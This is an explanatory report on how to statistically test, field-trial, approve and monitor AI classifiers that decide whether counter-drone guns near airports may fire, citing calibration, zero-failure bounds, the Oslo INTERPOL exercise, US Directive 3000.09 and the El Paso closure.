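The expected calibration error, a common summary, averages the gaps between the score and the true share, weighted by the number of passes. It is 0.06 here, but the gap is largest in the bottom row, where the gun would fire. The average score of 0.94 in that row implies 12 airliners among the 200 passes, when there were actually 40.

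The bottom row may combine passes with different error rates. Suppose 150 of its passes had images over 30 pixels wide, and 144 of those (96%) were drones. The other 50 had smaller images, and only 16 of those (32%) were drones. Rescaling all the scores so that 0.94 becomes 0.80 would make them too low for large images and leave them dangerously high for small ones. Calibration therefore also needs to be measured separately for each cell, with passes divided at least by pixels on target.

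Even perfect calibration would hold only for the test's mix of aircraft. In the test, 160 of 313 drones and 40 of 687 airliners scored in the bottom row's range, so a score in that range multiplies the odds of a drone by about 8.8. At the example airport, the odds would still be only about 1 to 16,600.

### Testing for "unknown"

To test whether a system answers "unknown" to unfamiliar input, the tester needs images of objects that the supplier used neither to train the classifier nor to tune the check that withholds the label. Balloons and kites are obvious candidates. Another useful test is to have the supplier retrain a copy of the classifier without one type of airliner, then show the copy images of that type. The test also needs images of familiar aircraft, because otherwise a system that answered "unknown" to everything would get a perfect score.

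Some invented results show how to read such a test:

| Object | Passes | Unknown | Drone | Airliner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar drones | 400 | 12 | 380 | 8 |
| Familiar airliners | 400 | 8 | 1 | 391 |
| Balloons | 200 | 150 | 38 | 12 |
| Turboprop airliners, left out of training | 200 | 90 | 22 | 88 |

The system labeled balloons "unknown" more often than turboprops, but the "drone" column matters more for a gun. The check failed on the 88 turboprops that the system called airliners, but those errors are harmless. The system called another 22 turboprops drones, 11% of the total, which suggests what might happen when a new type of airliner enters service.

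Unfamiliar input is common in a real sky. Loeb and colleagues collected 5.3 million tracks in their week near Las Vegas and could match only 0.84% of them to an aircraft, the Sun or the Moon. They also found birds, bees and leaves. A tester can run the classifier over a week of such recordings and review everything it labels as a drone.

A more cautious system raises more alarms that somebody has to examine. Domine and colleagues tried a deliberately simple search that flagged any object with a very winding path. Over five months it flagged about 80,000 of some 500,000 tracks, or more than 500 a day. After people reviewed them, 144 were still ambiguous, and those were probably ordinary objects too.

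### What zero errors prove

Suppose the system gets through n airliner passes without calling any of them a drone. If its true error rate is p and the passes are independent, the chance of that happening is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

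n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no complications and said it was valid for more than 30 cases. For the 300 error-free airliner passes in the earlier threshold example, the rule puts the upper limit on the error rate at 1%, which would be 2,920 airliners a year at the example airport.

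| Error rate to be shown | Error-free passes needed | Time at 800 passes a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 days |
| 1 per 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 year |
| 1 per million | 3 million | 10 years |
| 1 per 23 million | 69 million | 236 years |
| 3.4 per billion | 880 million | 3,000 years |

The last two rows are the break-even rate for the airport gun and the rate that allows one error in 1,000 years.

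The 95% describes the test procedure. A system whose true error rate is exactly at the limit would still pass one time in 20, so a supplier who tries 20 such versions and submits the best can expect one to pass by luck. The tester should know how many versions the supplier tried.

The rule also limits how fine the grid can be. Showing an error rate below one in 1,000 in each of 324 cells takes 972,000 passes if traffic is spread evenly across the cells, and more in practice because it won't be. With 30 passes per cell the total is only 9,720, but the upper limit on each cell's error rate is then about 10%. A test of that size can find cells with very high error rates but can't confirm that the rate in any cell is low.

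### Why 1,800 frames are one trial

Successive frames of an airliner are nearly identical, so if the system gets the first one right it will probably get the rest right too. They should not be counted as separate trials, because the derivation multiplies (1 − p) by itself once for each independent trial. An airliner that stays in view for a minute fills 1,800 frames at 30 frames per second, so 1,667 airliners supply 3 million frames in about two days. By counting every frame, a supplier could wrongly claim to have proved an error rate of one in a million. The 1,667 passes show only that the rate is below about 1 in 556.

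*TartanAviation* contains 3.1 million images, but they come from 550 recordings. If a classifier made no errors on any of the images, that would show an error rate per recording below about 1 in 183.

Separate passes can be related as well, for instance when they all take place on the same foggy evening. A rough correction from survey statistics is

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of observations in each group and r is the correlation between them, from 0 for unrelated outcomes to 1 for identical ones. With 1,800 frames in one group and r equal to 1, the answer is 1. With 800 passes a day and a correlation of only 0.01 between passes on the same day, 3 million passes are worth about 334,000, and the limit rises from one error per million to nine.

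Even when the results are counted correctly, the test itself still has errors. Domine and colleagues ended their search with 144 ambiguous tracks, but their 95% upper limit was 18,271 after allowing for the uncertainties in their whole system.

### What one error does

If the system makes one error, the tester asks which rate would produce one error or none only 5% of the time. With m now standing for the average number of errors expected in the test, n × p, the equation is

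e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05

and the solution is m = 4.74. The same method works for more errors.

| Errors seen | Upper limit | Passes needed to show 1 per million | Time at 800 passes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 3.0 million | 10 years |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 4.7 million | 16 years |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 6.3 million | 22 years |

One mislabelled airliner in the tenth year therefore adds six more years of testing, during which the system must make no further errors. The test plan should state in advance whether testing can be extended after an error, because extending it repeatedly until the results look good gives a bad system extra chances to pass.

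The supplier will want to correct the fault instead, but a retrained classifier may fail on images that the old one got right, so strictly the count goes back to zero. Running the new version on the old recordings takes far less than ten years, but those recordings are no longer a fair test, because they include a failure that the supplier has seen and trained against.

### Ways to need fewer passes

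A ten-year test is too long to be a practical requirement for approving a gun. Every shorter test replaces some of the aircraft passes with an assumption, which the tester should state next to the result.

One shortcut is to concentrate on the hardest cells. Suppose distant airliners in haze make up 1% of the traffic and account for practically all errors. An error rate of one in 10,000 in that cell adds only one per million to the overall rate, and the tester can show it with 30,000 passes instead of 3 million. At the example airport this saves no time, because only eight such passes occur each day and collecting 30,000 still takes ten years. At a hazier airport, where a fifth of the 800 daily passes are of this kind, it takes about six months.

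This limit holds only if the other 99% of passes are almost free of errors. If the system fails on one in a million of them, the overall rate is nearly double the limit, and testing 30,000 passes in haze can't reveal those failures. The limit also depends on the 1% figure, so a smoggy winter that raises the share of hazy passes to 3% triples the limit.

Another shortcut is to test the checks separately. If the classifier and the distance check each get through 3,000 passes without an error, we can be 95% confident for each that its failure rate is below one in 1,000. Multiplying the two limits gives one in a million from only 6,000 passes. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining such limits compounds the caution in each, so this figure is a little pessimistic. If the two checks fail independently, the true 95% limit is about one in 4 million, because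 their failure rates are unlikely to both be as high as their individual limits.

That small gain is worthless if the checks share causes of failure, which can raise the rate at which they fail together a hundredfold. The distance check has to work on the passes that the classifier gets wrong, and 3,000 ordinary passes may include few or none of those. Testers can partly solve this by forcing the label "drone" onto every recorded airliner and seeing whether the other checks stop the shot. Every pass then tests those checks, and testers can choose the small, hazy images that the classifier is most likely to get wrong. This works for the distance check only if a rangefinder or radar was running when the camera recorded the pass.

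The last option is to count earlier evidence. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using all available information when a test has produced no events, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". In its Bayesian approach, the tester starts with a range of plausible error rates and updates it with the results. If the previous version of a system had 2 million error-free passes and the tester counts them in full, the new version needs only 1 million more.

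The saving depends on how far the old test passes still apply. They probably still apply if only the mounting bracket has changed. If the supplier has retrained the network, though, the tester would have to assume that the new version fails at the same rate as the old one, which the test was meant to check.

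## Field trials, approval and checks in service

Recorded images can test a classifier and the rules around it, but a weapon also depends on its radar, radio links, clocks and crew. A field trial tests all of these together by flying real drones past the installed system. An approving authority then uses the results to decide how the system may be used, and somebody has to keep checking that the results still apply while the system is in service.

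### How a field trial works

Several companies say their detectors pick up 90% or 95% of drones. Geert De Cubber, a Belgian military roboticist, told Janes (2023) that without a standard test, "these performance claims are worthless". He leads COURAGEOUS, an EU-funded project that set out to write such a test. The European standards body CEN published the resulting method, CWA 18150, in *Unmanned aircraft systems* (2024), but says the document is not an official standard.

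A trial under the method goes roughly like this:

1. The organisers choose a scenario, such as a stadium or a land border, and mark out areas around the sensors. The system must raise an alarm for any drone in the monitored area, but not for one further out.
2. They write a script for each flight. One sample script sends a DJI Matrice 300 quadcopter between set waypoints at a height of 100 metres and a speed of 20 m/s.
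3. They put the same model of satellite-positioning logger on every drone and synchronise all the clocks. The script can't serve as the record of where a drone was, because wind pushes it off its route.
4. They add things that could confuse the system. A falconer may fly birds, loudspeakers may imitate traffic or a crowd, and transmitters may create fake drones. In some runs no drone flies at all.
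5. A "red team" flies the drones as an attacker would while the system records what it detects. Radars take turns because they can interfere with each other.
6. Software compares the system's tracks with the logged positions and calculates the scores.

An error of only one second in the system's clock makes a drone flying at 20 m/s appear 20 metres from its logged position.

CEN-CENELEC's *New CWA for monitoring the misuse of drones* (2024) says the method covers detecting, tracking and identifying a drone, but not disabling it. A gun could therefore score very well even if no one had tested the decision to fire. The project's own trials, in Greece, Belgium and Spain, used scenarios such as a political rally and land and sea borders. An airport is one of the method's ten standard scenarios, but CEN does not list it among those used in the trials.

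### Why a low false-alarm rate can hide airliners

CEN lists aircraft among the causes of false alarms, along with birds and rotating machinery. Its scoring measures don't separate these causes, so they give no airliner-as-drone error rate. The main measure is

false-alarm rate = false alarms / all alarms

This false-alarm rate is the share of alarms that are false, or one minus precision, so it depends on the mix of aircraft in the trial. Suppose a trial includes 100 drone flights and 20 airliner passes, and the system raises an alarm for 95 of the drones and 2 of the airliners. Its false-alarm rate is 2 / 97, or about 2%, although it misidentified 10% of the airliners as drones. With 200 airliner passes and the same error rates, the false-alarm rate would be about 17%.

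The measure is also not useful for runs without drones, because a single alarm makes the rate 100% and no alarms leave it undefined (0 / 0). For those runs, the testers need to count alarms per hour and how many airliners are labelled as drones per pass.

CEN's method doesn't produce the data for that second count, because only the drones and their pilots carry trackers. If an airliner flies through the trial, the record of true positions won't include it, and the scoring software may count a correct track of it as spurious. Testers could fix this cheaply by recording ADS-B throughout the trial and adding each aircraft to the record.

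### The exercise at Oslo airport

The international police organisation INTERPOL and the Norwegian police had already tested 17 counter-drone systems at Oslo's Gardermoen airport in September 2021. INTERPOL (2022) reports that more than 2,025 aircraft took off or landed during the three-day trial. The drones flew in a zone two kilometres square and about 120 metres high, and the airport used only one of its runways while the zone was active.

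Police pilots flew the drones. The organisers told the suppliers to expect one or more common models, but not which ones, and did not reveal how they would score the systems. One scenario in each category began with a 60-second pause before anyone switched the drone on, to check for systems that reported a drone after a while whether or not there was one.

The test was only partly blind. The suppliers' trained staff ran the systems and knew that a drone would normally appear during each test. A guard on an ordinary night shift has less training and far less reason to expect a drone.

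A system earned 50 points for detecting the drone, up to 50 for locating it within 100 metres, and fewer for details such as its speed and model. It lost 3 points for each false positive. INTERPOL acknowledges that a false positive can be as serious as a real drone, presumably because either can close an airport, yet a system that detected one drone and raised 16 false positives would still gain points overall.

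The table shows some of the results. INTERPOL gave the products code names, and the averages include a fixed 200 points for each flight.

| System | Sensors | Flights | Minutes | False positives | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TYR | Radar | 2 | 14 | 9 | 368 |
| FRIGG | Radar, camera | 3 | 23 | 10 | 263 |
| LODUR | Radar | 3 | 20 | 6 | 296 |
| BALDER | Radio, radar | 3 | 20 | 3 | 326 |
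| NJORD | Radio, radar, camera | 3 | 25 | 1 | 295 |
| LOKE | Radio, camera | 3 | 21 | 3 | 127 |

TYR had the best average score of the four radars in its test, although it raised a false positive about every 96 seconds. NJORD raised one in 25 minutes and scored lower. That ranking may be reasonable for a system that only alerts, but it should be nearly reversed for one that fires.

INTERPOL doesn't say what triggered the false positives, so nobody can tell from the results whether any system mistook an airliner for a drone. The systems would have had few chances to make that mistake, because traffic averaged about 28 aircraft an hour, or perhaps three during a seven-minute test.

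The averages also depend on which tests are counted. The BRAGE system had the highest average in the multi-sensor test, 399, but that figure leaves out a third flight in which it did not detect the drone. Including that flight lowers the average to 266 and puts BRAGE in third place. The summary also divides the radars' total score by 15 tests, although the results show only 11. Dividing by 11 raises the radar average from 223 to 304, which moves radar from last to first among the three types of system.

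INTERPOL draws several sensible lessons, including that buyers should test a system where they intend to use it. It also warns that modified or home-built drones might have produced different results. Its *Guidelines for Testing and Evaluation of Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS) Capabilities* (2023) build on a later exercise that tested the counter-drone operation for the 2022 World Cup.

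With either method, a trial for a gun should also run the system's complete decision to fire, with the gun disconnected, so that the testers can count the airliner passes in which it would have fired. The crew who will use the gun should operate the system during the trial. Enough runs should have no drone that the crew can't assume one is coming.

### Who approves a military weapon

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, introduced in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers weapons that can select and fire on targets without further human action, and weapons that need a person to choose the target. *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023) summarises its main requirements. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must work within limits of time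 and place, resist tampering, and be understandable to its operators. The directive also requires minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

The directive doesn't specify those thresholds, so a programme could allow its system to mistake an airliner for a drone once per 1,000 passes or once per billion.

Senior officials normally have to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before it enters service. Weapons that a person supervises and can stop are exempt from this review if they defend a staffed base against sudden or massed attacks and do not target people. A gun guarding an air base against drones could well qualify, even with an airport next door. It would still have to meet the testing requirements, but the senior officials might never see the results. A later revision could change which weapons are exempt, so an approval file should state which version of the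 directive it relies on.

The department's December 2024 manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, DoDM 5000.101, concerns operational testing, in which ordinary military users operate a weapon under realistic conditions. Such testing would correct one weakness of the Oslo exercise, where the suppliers' experts ran the equipment.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office behind the manual, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to cut its staff from 94 people to about 45. He argued that much of its work duplicated testing by the armed services. That may be true of some programmes, but the services also buy the weapons and want them quickly, so they have more reason than an outside office to overlook a bad result. The outside office still needs enough staff to review the results.

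Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, also requires a legal review of new weapons. A member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts one must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the treaty but reviews new weapons under its own policy.

The words "some or all" matter for a counter-drone gun because one that can't recognise airliners may be lawful in closed airspace but unlawful beside a working airport. An attacker must take feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians. To decide where the gun can lawfully be used, a lawyer needs error rates for the conditions in which it will operate, not just a single accuracy figure.

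Article 36 doesn't prescribe a test or require states to publish their reviews. Many states publish nothing, so outsiders usually can't tell what evidence the lawyers saw.

### Who approves a system at a civil site

A gun that police operate at an airport in peacetime mostly falls outside these military rules. The first obstacle to using one is usually a lack of legal authority. ASIS International's *Drone Reports Near U.S. Airports Reflect Rising Issue for Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a survey of security managers in which about 60% said they had no authority to act against a drone themselves. The legal obstacle is real, although the survey came from DroneShield, which sells counter-drone equipment and so has an interest in looser rules.

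In 2018 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, to test counter-drone equipment at airports. The FAA chose five, starting with Atlantic City. The tests were mainly meant to find out whether the equipment interferes with aircraft, navigation or air traffic control, and passing such a test does not show that a system can recognise an airliner. Interference is easy to cause. The organisers at Oslo found that refuelling an aircraft depended on Wi-Fi, which used the same frequencies they planned to jam.

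Zieliński (2026), in *AI-enabled defense-in-depth*, compares several sets of guidance on drone incidents at airports. He finds little about AI in those from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the UN's civil aviation body, and nothing about it in the airlines' own. He proposes a framework in which AI sorts and ranks possible threats for people to review. The paper gives no performance data for the framework, so it doesn't show how often those people would catch a mislabelled airliner.

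The most useful ideas come from rules for machine learning in aircraft:

- EASA published its first detailed proposal on trustworthy AI in aviation in November 2025 and asked for comments. Its earlier guidance dealt with systems that assist people or work alongside them, and left more independent systems for later.
- EUROCAE and SAE International, which write technical standards for aviation, have been preparing a joint standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It was still a draft in 2025.

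Under both approaches, a developer has to define the conditions in which the software will operate, show that the training and test data cover those conditions, and keep the two sets of data separate. The developer also has to check the software on the computer that will run it in service, because engineers often compress a neural network to make it run faster on a small computer, and the compressed version can label images differently from the version they tested.

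These rules apply to aircraft and air traffic equipment, so a gun on the ground doesn't have to meet them. A buyer can still require the same things in the contract.

### The closure at El Paso

Late on 10 February 2026, the FAA announced a ten-day closure of the airspace around El Paso, Texas. It reopened the airspace the next morning. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the government had responded to drones from Mexican cartels.

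News organisations, citing unnamed officials, reported instead that border agents had fired a counter-drone laser on loan from the military before the FAA had finished assessing the danger to air traffic. At least one target reportedly turned out to be a party balloon. Both accounts may be partly true, since cartels do fly drones across that border, but Duffy's does not easily explain the sudden ten-day closure.

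There is no public evidence that an image classifier labelled the balloon a drone, so the case can't be used to estimate any classifier's error rate. It is better evidence about coordination. Federal law already required the agencies to coordinate with the FAA when action against a drone might affect air safety. If the press accounts are right, they fired before that process was complete. Any changes they made afterwards did not prevent the military from striking a border agency drone with a laser later the same month.

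A written duty to coordinate is therefore weak protection by itself. The aviation authority should have to sign the site approval, and the gun's software should keep it from arming until a controller has confirmed the state of the airspace.

### Running silently beside human operators

Engineers can gather evidence about a system's performance at its intended site long before it is approved to fire. In silent running, they disconnect the gun and leave everything else running. The system tracks, classifies and decides, while the human operators do their usual job without seeing its output. Testers then compare the system's decisions with the operators' decisions and with flight data.

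Running the system silently exposes it to the site's real mix of traffic, weather and viewing angles. At Oslo, a camera system that had run silently for all three days could have seen roughly 2,000 airliners instead of the handful that passed during its tests. It would have seen very few drones, though, so testers still need scripted drone flights to measure detection.

The most valuable output is a record of near misses. Suppose a system runs silently at the example airport for six months, with these invented results:

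| Point in the decision | Airliner passes remaining |
|---|---|
| Entered the camera's view | 146,000 |
| Classifier said "drone" | 140 |
| Distance check also failed to object | 6 |
| Transponder check also failed to object | 0 |

The system would not have fired at any airliners, but for six of them, only the transponder check would have stopped it. The distance check failed on about 4% of the passes that fooled the classifier, which suggests that some conditions weaken both. The testers should look at all six recordings before deciding anything else.

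They will see those failures only if the software records the result of every check. Many programs stop as soon as one check blocks the shot, because the remaining checks can't change the outcome. If such a program ran the transponder check first, that check would block all 140 shots and the log would contain nothing about the distance check.

People also have to report near misses honestly. Wood argues that punishing developers for every failure produces "teams that show fewer errors", not necessarily teams that make fewer. Similarly, if one recorded near miss ends a contract or a career, a gun crew may leave the next one out of the log. Recording automatically and sending the recordings to someone outside the unit both help.

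### Giving permission in stages

An authority can approve a system in stages, up to automated engagement, and require evidence from each stage before allowing the next.

| Stage | What the system may do | Evidence for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Record its decisions | It would have fired at scripted drones and at no airliners |
| Alert | Show its labels to operators | Operators reject planted wrong labels |
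| Aim | Point the gun while a person fires | Investigators have explained every near miss |
| Fire | Fire unless a person stops it, within set limits | None, but the checks continue |

Testers plant false labels to measure whether operators catch the system's mistakes. With the gun disconnected, they play a recording of an airliner, mark it "drone" and see whether the operator approves the shot. If operators approve 13 of 20 such shots, they are doing no better than the students in the automation-bias experiment, and the system shouldn't move to the next stage until the training or the display has improved.

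Many systems should never reach the last stage, in which the software fires by itself. Near a busy airport, this might save two seconds against a drone that carries only a camera, but it would risk firing on a passenger aircraft that the software had mistaken for a drone.

Permission should cover only a specific combination of software version, camera, lens, site, weather limits and state of the airspace. If any of these changes, the system goes back to an earlier stage until somebody has checked the effect.

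### Stop conditions

The authority should write down in advance what takes the permission away. Otherwise the people who decide after a bad event will be the ones who most want the gun to keep working. Some conditions should act at once:

- An airliner meets every condition for firing, even if the operator stops the shot.
- Visibility falls below the range in the tests.
- A check against a fixed mast shows that the camera or compass is out of line.

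Others depend on a count. If the authority expects two near misses a month, based on silent running, it shouldn't stop the system after three. Six or more in a month would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, so six is a reasonable limit. The software should also flag a sudden rise in "unknown" labels, which might mean that a new type of aircraft has arrived or that the lens is dirty.

The Oslo exercise had a clear stop procedure. When the control tower wanted the airspace back, the commander called "no play" over the radio. The red team leader confirmed that every drone was on the ground, observers confirmed that the suppliers' equipment was off, and the communications regulator checked with a spectrum analyser. The commander raised a green flag and returned the zone to the tower only after these checks.

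The sample timetable for this takes four minutes, which is fine for a planned handover. But an airliner on approach covers nearly 17 kilometres in that time. A gun needs a lock that takes effect in well under a second, and any operator or controller should be able to trigger it. Unlocking can be slow and should require two people.

### Retesting after a change

Small changes to a camera can have large effects on a classifier. A new lens changes the number of pixels that cover the aircraft, and an update to the camera's software may sharpen edges or compress the image differently. Directive 3000.09 requires new tests after changes to a weapon, including software tests to confirm that its safety features still work.

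A new location can expose a fault in unchanged software. Wood recounts how six American F-22 fighters crossing the Pacific in 2007 lost their navigation, fuel systems and some of their communications at the International Date Line, apparently because crossing it triggered a fault in the code. INTERPOL recommends regular retests at fixed sites too, because a new building within range can reduce what a counter-drone system detects.

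Repeating every test after every update would be impractical, so a quicker first step is to run the old and new versions side by side on the same live video. If they give the same label on 19,970 of 20,000 airliner passes, a person can review the other 30 in an afternoon. If the new version labelled 12 airliners as drones that the old one had identified correctly, the update isn't ready, whatever its average accuracy. The comparison can't reveal mistakes that both versions make, so it works only if there was already good evidence that the old version was accurate.

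Urgent updates need a different arrangement, since an attacker may introduce a new drone that the approved classifier doesn't recognise. The new version can raise alerts from the first day, but the gun may fire only when both versions classify the target as a drone. This can't increase the number of airliners that the classifier stage labels as drones, because the old version can still block each one. However, the gun can't fire on the new drone until the update has passed its tests.

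### Whether slow approval costs lives

They would often be right to complain. Suppose a city faces 1,000 attack drones a year, and a new gun would stop 300 that now get through and kill 150 people. Delaying the gun by six months would lead to 75 deaths that it could have prevented. If the airspace is closed, no airliners are flying, so a delay to prove that the gun can recognise them protects nobody during those six months.

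The result is different at the example airport, where a gun would save about two lives a year but kill about 44 people if the complete system fired at one airliner per million passes. Even if an untested system has only a 5% chance of being that bad and a 95% chance of being perfect, waiting a year is slightly better.

Wood defends military development, saying that test failures are a normal part of engineering and shouldn't lead governments to abandon a weapon. He also accepts that a system with a dangerous fault is not ready for deployment. His argument therefore supports testing early and often.

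The DroneShield survey describes a similar complaint among civil operators, who can detect and classify a drone but then have to wait for outside permission. ASIS International reports that a JetBlue pilot described a collision with a drone on approach to New York's JFK airport in mid-2026. The aircraft landed safely and an inspection found no damage. Shooting at that drone would have been a poor response, even with quick approval, because the airliner was right beside it.

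The authority can avoid much of the conflict by approving the gun for closed airspace first. That approval can lapse when flights resume, and testing for civil traffic can start long before then. There are no airliners to watch at the gun's own site, but a country at war could put the same camera, rangefinder and software beside an airport in a neighbouring country, without the gun, and let them run silently. The system would still need a period of silent running at home, because the weather and flight paths would differ somewhat. But its owners could already have a year of evidence about airliners by the time the first passenger flights returned.
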